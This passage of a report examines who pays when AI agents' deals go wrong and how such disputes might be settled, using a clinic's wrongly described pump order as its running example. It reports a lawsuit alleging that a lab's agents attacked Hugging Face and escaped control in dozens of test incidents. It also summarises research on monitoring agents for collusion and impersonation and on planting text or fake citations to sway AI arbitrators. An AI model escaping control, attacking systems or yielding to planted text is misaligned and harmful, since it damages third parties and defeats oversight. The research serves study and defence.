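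The European Commission also proposed rules on evidence for negligence claims, in its AI Liability Directive (2022). The directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the product liability rules, it was meant to help any type of victim, including businesses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. A European clinic with a fault-based claim therefore depends on its own country's law.

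Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance. It advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. Such guidance can still influence a lawsuit, since a court may consult it to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

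Australia is further from binding rules on who answers for agents. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that a parliamentary committee had issued its final report in November 2026 with more than 40 recommendations. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the committee wants the law to be able to hold a person or company accountable for a task done by an agent if they would have been responsible for it without the agent (Recommendation 22). The recommendation does not bind the government, and it leaves open how a court should choose between several companies.

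The Australian government is separately considering whether to make it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against harmful behaviour by its models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. This would punish developers but would not by itself compensate a buyer.

### Two states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. According to Bot Mutiny's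 *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the complaint appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged violations. The case is therefore a poor model for the clinic, which wants compensation for a private loss, but it may produce evidence useful to private claimants. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, and a finding to that effect would help claimants prove that such harm was foreseeable.

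Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is legally closer to the clinic's problem because it includes claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of fault), but its facts are less similar because it concerns ChatGPT as a chatbot. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten counts. A ruling on the strict liability claim could help show whether American courts will treat language models as products.

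### When several companies share the harm

Combining agents from several companies makes foreseeability harder to judge. In Srinivasan's example, company X's agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and no person chose that combination. Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The doctrine assumes that someone selected the parts, so a court would have to decide whether company X had "assembled" a product whose components its agent picked during the task.

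Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm. Company X could therefore be liable even if it had no way to foresee how three strangers' agents would interact. A developer that advertises its agent's ability to work with other companies' agents can expect some of those agents to give false answers.

Srinivasan also argues that California's new law does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. But the law's wording suggests that all three do, because it covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. It does not specify how they should divide the damages.

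Suppose a patient in the US suffers $100,000 in losses because of a wrongly described pump. A jury finds the supplier 50% at fault, the vendor of the checking agent 30% and the clinic 20%. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them, and a company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. The difference matters most if the vendor is bankrupt:

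| | All three can pay | Vendor bankrupt, several liability | Vendor bankrupt, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pays | $50,000 | $50,000 | $71,429 |
| Vendor pays | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Clinic pays | $20,000 | $20,000 | $28,571 |
| Patient receives | $100,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

The last column assumes that the supplier and the clinic divide the vendor's $30,000 in proportion to their fault, 50 to 20. Not every state divides an unpaid share this way. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for pain and suffering. The European Union's directive allows joint and several liability among companies liable for the same damage.

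Juries set these percentages by weighing how badly each party behaved and how much it contributed, not by using a formula such as the Shapley value. Srinivasan argues that courts cannot do this properly without a record of each handoff between agents, and wants regulators to require one. Joint and several liability makes such records less important to the patient, who needs to prove only that each defendant is liable. The companies then have to argue over the shares at their own expense.

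Courts can sometimes help a victim who cannot show which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The same reasoning could apply to two agents if both operators were careless and neither kept logs. It would be harder to apply if several of the possible culprits had been careful, or if one of them was not part of the case.

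Contracts can move the loss again. The vendor of the clinic's checking agent might limit its liability to one year's fees. If the clinic paid $1,200 a year, it could recover no more than that from the vendor, whatever share of the fault a court assigned. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm.

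The European directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under its rules. Companies can still shift some losses among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied defective software.

A victim may also be unable to find the operator. The directive partly addresses this by making distributors liable in some cases. If the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule can apply to online consumer marketplaces. An agent run anonymously on the open internet may have no distributor.

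### Who should pay

Making deployers liable is the simplest option for victims. The clinic knows which company it bought from, and that company chose to let an agent answer customers. A deployer also sets the agent's tasks and spending limits. However, it may be unable to inspect or repair the underlying model, or the other companies' agents that its own agents deal with. It could try to recover its losses from the developer, but a liability cap might limit how much it gets back.

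Gabison and Xian note that many scholars instead favour strict product liability for AI developers. Victims would not have to investigate how an opaque model was trained, and developers would have a financial reason to prevent errors before release. The main objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with it. The developer could have to pay because a clinic ignored its instructions and let an agent spend $8,000 without approval. The victim would also still have to prove causation, which is the harder problem when four agents took part.

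Another approach is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Suppose the supplier could check the pump's voltage once for $20, while each of its 100 customers would need to spend $5 to check it themselves. Having the supplier check saves $480, so the supplier should bear the loss if it does not. But the cheapest solution depends on the facts. If only one customer needs an unusual voltage, that customer can probably prevent the mistake more cheaply. Companies could spend years in court arguing over these costs, and might not know who was liable until the case ended.

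Clear rules can reduce this uncertainty if companies can contract around them. Gabison and Xian recommend that lawmakers and courts first settle who is liable and then let developers and users reallocate the risk by contract. This seems reasonable for the pump order, where both sides are businesses and can price the risk. It works less well when a small clinic has to accept a developer's standard terms, and not at all for a patient who never agreed to any terms. For injuries to outsiders, joint and several liability has the advantage of placing the risk that one company cannot pay on the other companies, which can bargain with one another in advance.

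Srinivasan suggests that, when agents from several developers combine without human authorisation, lawmakers could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. A victim would know whom to sue first, but the developer might have had no part in choosing the agent that failed. If the presumption were too hard to rebut, developers might stop their agents from using unfamiliar services, including good ones from small companies.

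A more radical idea is to give agents legal status of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a category of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. An agent with this status could hold money and be sued, so a victim could collect compensation from it even if its owner had disappeared. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and Utah has since barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

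The best objection to making agents legal persons is that a company could give an agent $100, let it make $8,000 deals and leave the other side to sue an agent that can't pay. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a larger fund or insurance for each agent, but they could impose the same requirement on the company without creating a new legal person. The case for separate legal status is stronger for agents with no identifiable operator, since there is no company to sue. But someone would still have to pay into the fund before the agent caused any harm, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has little reason to do that.

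## Procedures for settling disputes over agents' dealings

Suppose the clinic asks for its $8,000 back and the supplier refuses. The clinic could sue, but a lawyer might cost more than the pumps, and the case could take months. Businesses often avoid court by agreeing in advance to arbitration, in which a third party, or a procedure both sides have accepted, decides the dispute. Several groups have proposed versions of this for deals between agents, but the only procedure in wide use is the card chargeback, which banks designed for human shoppers.

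### Who can settle what

Agents that work for the same organisation can disagree too. The clinic's buying agent might propose ordering the pumps today while its checking agent recommends waiting for a data sheet. The clinic can settle this by any rule it likes, such as letting the checking agent stop any order, having the planning agent choose, or sending the question to the purchasing manager. Nobody outside the clinic has to accept the rule, and the clinic can change it the same day if it works badly.

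A dispute with the supplier is different because neither company can impose a decision on the other. Both have to accept the procedure, either in their contract or by joining a marketplace or card network that has one. They also need a decision-maker that neither controls and a way to transfer the money once a decision is made. The companies can agree on all this more easily before the sale, when neither knows which of them will be complaining, than after the pumps have arrived, when the supplier gains from delay.

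The type of dispute depends on whose interests conflict, not on where the agents run. If the clinic wants the vendor of its checking agent to pay for the missed voltage, the dispute is between two principals, even though the agent worked only for the clinic.

### Questions for software and questions for judgement

Software can answer some questions in a dispute from the records alone, such as whether the supplier's key signed a message, whether an order exceeded $9,000 or whether a credential had expired. Even with complete and genuine records, it cannot so easily settle whether the pumps were fit for a hospital ward, or what "standard voltage" meant to two companies in different countries.

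de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, divide a disputed transaction into six questions: whether the agent was allowed to act, what it did, whether that met the obligation, who caused any failure, how large the loss was, and what should happen to the money. They argue that payment systems deal with permission and leave open whether the buyer got what it asked for. In the pump order, the buying agent had authority, the payment was valid and 40 pumps arrived, but the clinic cannot use them.

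Acceptance criteria are the conditions a delivery must meet to count as performance of the contract. If they are specific enough, software can check some matters that would otherwise need human judgement. A person has to interpret "suitable for our wards", but a program can compare "120 volts" with a manufacturer's data sheet. However, the parties have to think of each condition before the sale, and a buyer who specifies the voltage may forget to specify the plug type.

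Unclear specifications may be a common cause of disputes. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service, concern an ambiguous specification rather than whether someone did the work. Stone cites only the Kleros website for this, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### Card chargebacks

A buyer who pays by card can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment. The bank categorizes the complaint, usually credits the buyer and recovers the money through the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence to contest the reversal. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide.

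If the clinic had paid by card, it would complain that the pumps were not as described, rather than deny that its agent placed the order. It would send the signed promise of 120 volts with a photograph of a pump's label. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services, the merchant bears the loss in such cases unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the buyer's instructions. If the supplier's catalogue correctly gave 230 volts, the supplier could send that page, and someone at the bank would have to decide whether it counted for more than the signed promise.

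Card networks have started to write rules for agents, but these mostly cover identity and consent. Visa released its framework on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Chargeflow reports that under the October edition of Visa's rules, cardholders are responsible for what a registered agent provider does as if they had made the payment themselves. Visa has not created a separate procedure for agents' purchases, so disputes go through the existing categories.

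Those categories mainly concern fraud and the seller's conduct, so they fit badly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* repeats an example from lawyers at the law firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route and under budget, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, yet the airline sold what the agent ordered. American Express has promised to cover eligible cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistake, but Chargeflow notes that American Express did not explain in its announcement how merchants will be affected.

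Merchants, conversely, worry about customers who merely regret a purchase. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that such customers can plausibly claim that the agent exceeded its authority, because people often give agents loose instructions. Large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the company that runs the payment platform, but small ones may lack the bargaining power. Merchants also lose some of their usual evidence when an agent buys. They often defend a sale by showing that the customer browsed the site from a familiar device, but an agent's device and network address may belong to the company that runs it.

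Agents already pay with real cards. Visa has a programme in which banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants, and OpenAI launched a wallet for some US subscribers of ChatGPT in November 2026. But Chargeflow found no public figures on how often buyers dispute agents' purchases, so nobody outside the industry can tell how well chargebacks work for these purchases. Companies that pay each other by bank transfer or in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) generally can't use chargebacks.

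### Matching records to rules on a shared ledger

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose to automate much of the process. In their design, a regulator or a group of regulators collects agents' records and looks for broken rules:

1. Each agent signs its prompts, replies, tool calls and results, and sends them to the regulator's database.
2. Once 128 records have arrived, the regulator's software checks their signatures and combines them into a Merkle tree. It writes the root to a permissioned ledger and keeps the records themselves off the ledger.
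3. If a task goes wrong or agents' messages conflict, the software retrieves the relevant records and checks them against the root.
4. The software compares the records with a list of rules. An agent breaks a rule if, for example, it exceeds its task, uses a tool without permission, or contradicts a tool's output or another agent.
5. The software sends the ledger a code for the violation, a penalty and proof that the evidence was in the batch. A program on the ledger verifies this submission and applies the penalty, such as restricting what the agent may do.

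The ledger's program can confirm that the sales agent's answer was among the 128 records, but not that the regulator's software applied the rules correctly. The participants therefore still have to trust whoever runs that software.

The result for the pump order would depend on the supplier's catalogue. If the catalogue listed 230 volts and the sales agent looked up the pump but answered "120 volts", the agent's reply contradicted a tool's output, and software could detect this without any knowledge of pumps. If the catalogue wrongly listed 120 volts, the records would be consistent and the software would find no violation, although the clinic still could not use the pumps. Even in the first case, Hu and colleagues describe penalties for the agent but no refund for the clinic.

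Their experiments measured detection and speed. For detection, they used TAMAS, a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, with agents running on the small open model Qwen3-8B. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. Their system scored highest on all six types of attack, including impersonation and collusion. On average, it scored 15.0% higher than R-Judge, in which GPT-4o judges the record, and 16.6% higher than AgentMonitor, a trained detector. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a score of 0.60 to 0.69.

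Hu and colleagues measured the time from when a batch was full until its root was final on the ledger. The median stayed under 174 milliseconds and the 99th percentile under 323 milliseconds, even with the largest number of agents tested. These figures exclude the time to fill a batch, which would be more than an hour in a small marketplace that produced two records a minute.

Neither experiment tested whether the system's rulings would be right. TAMAS contains attacks, but the pump order may have failed because of an honest mistake. The timing results show how quickly the system stores evidence, only a small part of settling a dispute. To test the rulings, researchers would need disputes with known correct outcomes, including some in which nobody broke a rule.

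### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

Stone's Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), a draft from September 2026, comes closer to what the clinic needs because it can return the buyer's money. It covers only sales between US businesses. The buyer pays into escrow, which means that a third party holds the money until the conditions for releasing it are met. A dispute over the pumps would proceed like this:

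1. Before trading, each company signs an arbitration mandate that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. Its agent's credential contains a hash of this document, so the company cannot change the terms for a deal already under way.
2. The clinic's money goes into escrow, and the supplier ships the pumps.
3. An agent that notices a problem can raise a flag, which warns its principal but does not start a case. Only a principal, or someone it has appointed such as a compliance team, can file a dispute and pay the fee.
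4. Both companies submit evidence, which the system links in a hash chain. A random draw that anyone can verify selects the arbitrators from the pool.
5. The arbitrators sign a ruling that releases the money to the seller, refunds the buyer or splits the sum.
6. Payment software checks the ruling's signatures and moves the money.

If nobody files in time, the supplier gets the money. Letting only principals file fits agents' legal status as tools and stops a faulty agent from starting hundreds of cases. But someone at the clinic has to read the flag and act on it before it expires.

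A companion draft, *ATXN* (Stone, 2026), defines the transactions that ADRP covers. For physical goods, it asks for a delivery receipt signed by an outside carrier. Companies can trade without independent proof of delivery, but their deal then does not qualify for independent adjudication. The receipt would show that 40 pumps reached the clinic, but not what voltage they run on.

ADRP sorts disputes into two classes:

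| For software to resolve | For arbitrators to resolve |
|---|---|
| A broken hash chain or an invalid signature | A delivery that fails the acceptance criteria |
| An action outside the agent's mandate | Criteria that are missing, vague or contradictory |
| A revoked or expired credential | A late delivery, unless the order sets a deadline that software can check |
| Timestamps in an impossible order | A delivery that meets the criteria but is unfit for its purpose |
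| Outside data that contradicts the record | |

The division of disputes between arbitrators and software is not yet settled. The April version of ATXN sends disputes over an agent's mandate to arbitrators, while the September version of ADRP sends them to software. The software for resolving disputes also looks incomplete. Stone's function takes a ruling that an arbitrator has already signed, checks the signatures and copies out the verdict. It has no step for determining, for example, whether an order exceeded its limit, although Stone forbids sending that kind of dispute to arbitrators.

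### Overriding a proof without changing it

A tamper-evident record can be genuine and still support the wrong payment. Suppose the clinic's log correctly shows that the supplier shipped 40 pumps of the model ordered, so the payment software is ready to release the money. If arbitrators then side with the clinic, they cannot edit the log without breaking its hash chain.

ADRP solves this by adding the ruling as a new record, which contains the final hash of the original log, the verdict, the time of signing and proof that the arbitrator had authority at that time. Payment software that finds a valid ruling follows it, and if an appeal produces another, the software follows the later one. The original log stays intact, so a reader can see both what the agents did and how the arbitrators judged it.

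Because the latest ruling takes precedence, an arbitrator who falsified the time of signing could change which ruling applies. Stone therefore proposes that three of five independent timestamping services confirm the time. This safeguard would still fail if three of the services colluded.

### The pump order under ADRP

The value of an order determines who decides the case. ADRP sends disputes over more than $1,000 to human arbitrators and smaller ones to AI models. The table compares the clinic's order with one for only four pumps:

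| | 40 pumps, $8,000 | 4 pumps, $800 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 14 days | 72 hours |
| Filing fee (10%) | $800 | $80 |
| Arbitrators | Human panel, with optional legal review | AI panel |
| Time to rule | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to appeal | 48 hours | 12 hours |

The clinic gets its fee back if it wins. It forfeits half if it loses but brought new evidence, and all of it if the panel finds the claim frivolous. The short time limits may cause more trouble than the fees, because if the pumps sat in a storeroom for three weeks before anyone plugged one in, the supplier would already have the money.

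Low pay may also deter human arbitrators. Together they receive 2% of the transaction's value, or $160 for the clinic's order. Three arbitrators splitting that equally would earn about $53 each for reading the evidence and ruling within a day, unless forfeited fees added to their pay.

Stone's example shows how a panel might treat an unclear order. A small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland", meaning Portland, Oregon, but the order contains no acceptance criteria and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. An AI panel returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel's side $75, and the business forfeits half of its $25 fee. This seems harsh on the hotel, which supplied the room that the business's own agent had booked.

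A voltage check in the clinic's order would make the arbitrators' job easier. ADRP adds such checks to the cart mandate, the AP2 record of what the buyer approved. A check can look for a pattern in a piece of text, test the format and values of a data file, run an agreed program or require human review. The result depends on what the delivery record contains:

| Check in the order | Voltage in the delivery record | What happens |
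|---|---|---|
| No checks | Any | Arbitrators decide what the clinic asked for |
| Voltage must be 120 | 230, from the manufacturer's data | The check fails, and arbitrators decide the claim |
| Voltage must be 120 | 120, entered wrongly by the supplier | The check passes, and the case resolves automatically |

ADRP classes a failed check as a question of quality, so it does not bring an automatic refund. But it gives the arbitrators a much simpler question, since they no longer have to work out what the clinic wanted. When the supplier's record is wrong, the check works against the clinic, because the software reads the record rather than testing the pump. The clinic would then have to argue that the manufacturer's data contradicts the record, or that the pumps are unfit for their purpose despite passing the check. Stone does not explain how such a claim would get past the automatic resolution.

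### Missed deadlines and control of the arbitrators

ADRP gives conflicting instructions for cases where arbitrators fail to rule in time. Its table of settings specifies a refund to the buyer, which would return the clinic's $8,000 without anyone judging the claim. The text instead recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel, and warns against letting an overloaded or unavailable panel trigger an automatic transfer. The text's approach is safer because, with automatic refunds, a buyer who expected to lose could gain by overwhelming the arbitrators. Until Stone corrects the table, two programs that both follow the draft could send the same money to different places.

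The random draw prevents either company from picking its arbitrators, but Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, selects the pool they are drawn from. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the pool and suggests a decentralised pool as a later remedy. A clinic that had brought SwarmSync only one sale might worry that the pool would favour a supplier that had brought it thousands.

ADRP is an Internet-Draft that Stone submitted to the IETF as an individual, which anyone can do. The IETF has neither endorsed it nor put it on a path to becoming a standard, although its format can make it look more official than it is. The current version expires on March 8, 2027.

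Stone reports no real disputes that ADRP has settled. The draft calls for a 90-day pilot before launch, in which the system would run alongside real trades. The pilot would test whether people write good enough acceptance criteria and whether at least 60% of disputes resolve automatically. Two of the nine AI agents that helped design the protocol estimated a less than 50% chance that a typical order would have sufficient criteria. Those estimates are guesses, but much of the protocol's promised speed depends on orders having sufficient criteria.

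### A common format for different methods

An earlier draft with a similar name, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), leaves more choices to the parties. It standardises the messages in a case, such as the filing, response, evidence and award. The parties choose the method, which can be mediation, arbitration, a ruling by a technical expert or a combination. The decision-makers can be people, AI systems or a mixed panel.

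A technical expert would probably be enough for the pump order. An engineer could read the label on a pump, confirm that it needs 230 volts and apply a refund formula from the contract. The service would issue the award both as data for payment software and as a signed PDF for people to read.

Kotecha has agents file and answer claims themselves, which ADRP does not allow. This is faster, but riskier for companies that do not watch their agents closely. If the supplier's agent ignored the notice of a claim, the service could rule for the clinic by default before any employee knew about the dispute.

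Kotecha describes his company, Consulate, as the first to run the protocol in production, but the draft gives no count of real cases. Its figure of 15,420 completed cases for one AI arbitrator is sample data that illustrates the format. That version of the draft expired on April 17, 2026.

### Requiring a minimum quality of evidence

Whoever decides a dispute may rely on weak evidence, such as an agent's own assurance that it did the job. RAILS, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan developed at the company Evolutionairy AI, has the parties agree beforehand on the weakest class of evidence that can support a payment. From weakest to strongest, with examples from the pump order, the classes are:

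| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own report | An unsigned claim that the pumps match the order |
| A statement the agent signed | "Yes, 120 volts", signed by the sales agent |
| A witness's statement, or a receipt from an outside system | An independent engineer's signed report, or the manufacturer's signed data sheet |
| A record from secured hardware | A voltage reading signed by tamper-resistant test equipment |
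| A mathematical proof | A proof that a program calculated the price correctly |

Witness statements and receipts share a row because de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan do not rank one above the other. A witness reports seeing something happen, while a receipt shows that an outside system recorded it.

Several verifiers, which can be programs, language models or people, then judge the delivery. Each has to declare which evidence it used, and its verdict counts as only as strong as the weakest item. Verifier i's vote has the weight

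weightᵢ = Wᵢ × 1[class(Bᵢ) ≥ φ]

where Wᵢ is the verifier's reliability score, Bᵢ is the evidence it used and φ is the agreed minimum. The term in brackets equals 1 if all of the evidence meets the minimum and 0 if any of it does not. The verdict with the most weight wins.

Suppose the clinic and the supplier had set an outside receipt as the minimum evidence for a vote to count. A language model with a reliability score of 0.9 reads the sales agent's signed promise and approves the delivery. A program with a score of 0.8 compares the manufacturer's data sheet with the order and rejects it. The model's vote has a weight of 0 because a signed promise falls below the minimum, so the rejection wins by 0.8 to 0.

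The same method can identify mistakes by the buyer's own agent. In one of de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's examples, a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger, but a shopping agent orders a 65-watt one for $45, within its $60 limit. RAILS would find that the purchase did not meet the user's request, assign the fault to the agent and instruct the card network to hold the payment. But the merchant shipped exactly what the agent ordered, so reversing the sale would make the merchant bear the cost of the agent's mistake unless the agent's provider paid.

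De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the evidence rule by giving nine language models 180 invented cases. When the only evidence was an agent's report that it had finished the work, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of defective work. The four models that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the legitimate work. With the evidence rule in place, no defective work was approved, whichever model judged it.

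That perfect score follows from the rule, which rejects any verdict that rests on an agent's own report, whether the work is good or bad. In a separate simulation, setting a high minimum class of evidence for every deal blocked all payments, while lowering the minimum for cheaper deals let 40.7% through. The rule depends on verifiers being honest about what evidence they used, and it guarantees only that the evidence was of the agreed class, not that the verdict was correct.

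de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe the part of RAILS that issues decisions as deployed, but they report no results from real transactions. They also accept that RAILS adds little where a buyer can cheaply check a delivery itself. The pump order may be such a case. If the money were in escrow, the clinic's software could compare the manufacturer's data sheet with the order before releasing it, and the clinic would need a panel only if the supplier contested the result.

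## Human and AI arbitrators: reliability and legal force

Suppose the supplier contests the clinic's claim and an arbitrator, human or AI, has to decide it. The clinic needs a ruling that is probably right and that a court will enforce if the supplier refuses to pay. Researchers have tested how well AI models decide legal questions, though mostly on invented or summarised cases. Enforcement depends on arbitration law, which legislators wrote with human arbitrators in mind.

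### How closely models follow the law

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver has badly injured his passenger, and the judge must decide which state's law sets her damages. Nebraska would let her recover $750,000 for pain and similar losses, while Kansas would limit her to $250,000. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, which legal test the court had to use and whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic.

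GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or any of the models.

The 52% figure probably makes the judges look worse than they are. They had 50 minutes and no clerks. Half the versions used a flexible test, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allowed only one answer. The judges also seemed reluctant to cut an injured woman's compensation. Only 31% applied the Kansas limit, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. People would disagree about whether this was an error or a just result.

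The same tension could arise in the pump order if the supplier's terms gave its data sheet priority over anything its sales agent says. A model that follows rules strictly would probably enforce that term, while a human arbitrator might look for a reason not to.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on a war crimes appeal and found that sympathy for the defendant affected the judges. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Law students behaved much like GPT-4o, so strict rule-following may not be a sign of good judgement.

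### Repeating and reordering a case

A fair arbitrator should give the same answer to the same case. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three older models 500 legal questions, repeating each question 20 times per model. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. The models agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time, which is about chance, though the questions came from hard US appeals in which one judge had dissented.

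*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 split decisions from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judge. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models, and in up to 58% for the small ones.

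Some of those changes may be random. If a model gives its more common answer with probability s, two runs will disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 92% of the time in one configuration, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases. That is more than the 11% that changed after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so randomness could account for changes in about 6% of cases. Its winner changed in 18% of trials, so the order probably mattered. An arbitration service could run every case in both orders and send those with different results to a person.

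The quality of the advocate also affected the rulings. When the large commercial models arbitrated, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of trials, even though each argued both sides of the cases. Some effect is desirable, because an arbitrator should respond to good arguments. But a supplier that could afford a better model to write its submissions would have an advantage unrelated to the pumps.

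Appeals carry a different risk because some models readily reverse their own rulings. Suttle and Lillis showed models their own earlier decision, followed by an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 55% to 66% of cases, compared with 6% to 11% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Claude saw the same argument without its earlier decision, it changed its answer in only 11% to 18% of cases. An appeal should therefore go to a new arbitrator that hears both sides.

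### Misleading text in the evidence

A party could also slip text meant to influence an AI arbitrator into its evidence. Crude attempts may backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, and most graders ignored text addressed to them. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with one such note, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. Fake citations worked better, changing about 30% of verdicts. The tests used general tasks rather than legal disputes.

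Models may be especially likely to accept false sources on legal questions. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how one EU law affects another, then altered details such as dates and exceptions in the reference documents. The models tended to rely on the altered documents over what they had learned in training, and larger models were more susceptible. The same models handled medical references better. The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, so the newest commercial models may do better.

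Ordinary software can remove much of this risk by fetching each cited law or case from an official database before passing it to the model. For the pump order, the software could get the data sheet directly from the manufacturer and ignore the supplier's copy.

### Human disagreement and panels of models

Human decision-makers can also disagree widely. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one examiner gave a Thai bar exam answer a 1 because it left out the decisive legal provision, while another gave it a 7 because the conclusion was correct. Three AI models gave it 5.5 to 6. A single answer cannot show how often examiners disagree this much, and the models' agreement does not mean their scores were right.

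Panels are a traditional safeguard against one person's bad judgement. If each member is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. The models classified pairs of short sentences, for example by whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

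The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes helped little. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

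Kohli's tasks were not legal, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found a similar pattern in legal cases, where their three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. An AI panel for the pump order might therefore give the clinic little more protection than one good model. An engineer who reads the label on a pump would probably help more than another model.

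### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, already uses AI in binding cases. It opened its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025 (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service takes two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without live witnesses, and both parties must opt in.

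Despite the name, a person decides every case. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. Each party submits its claims, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the party corrects any mistakes.
2. The AI prepares a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both parties can comment.
3. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
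4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

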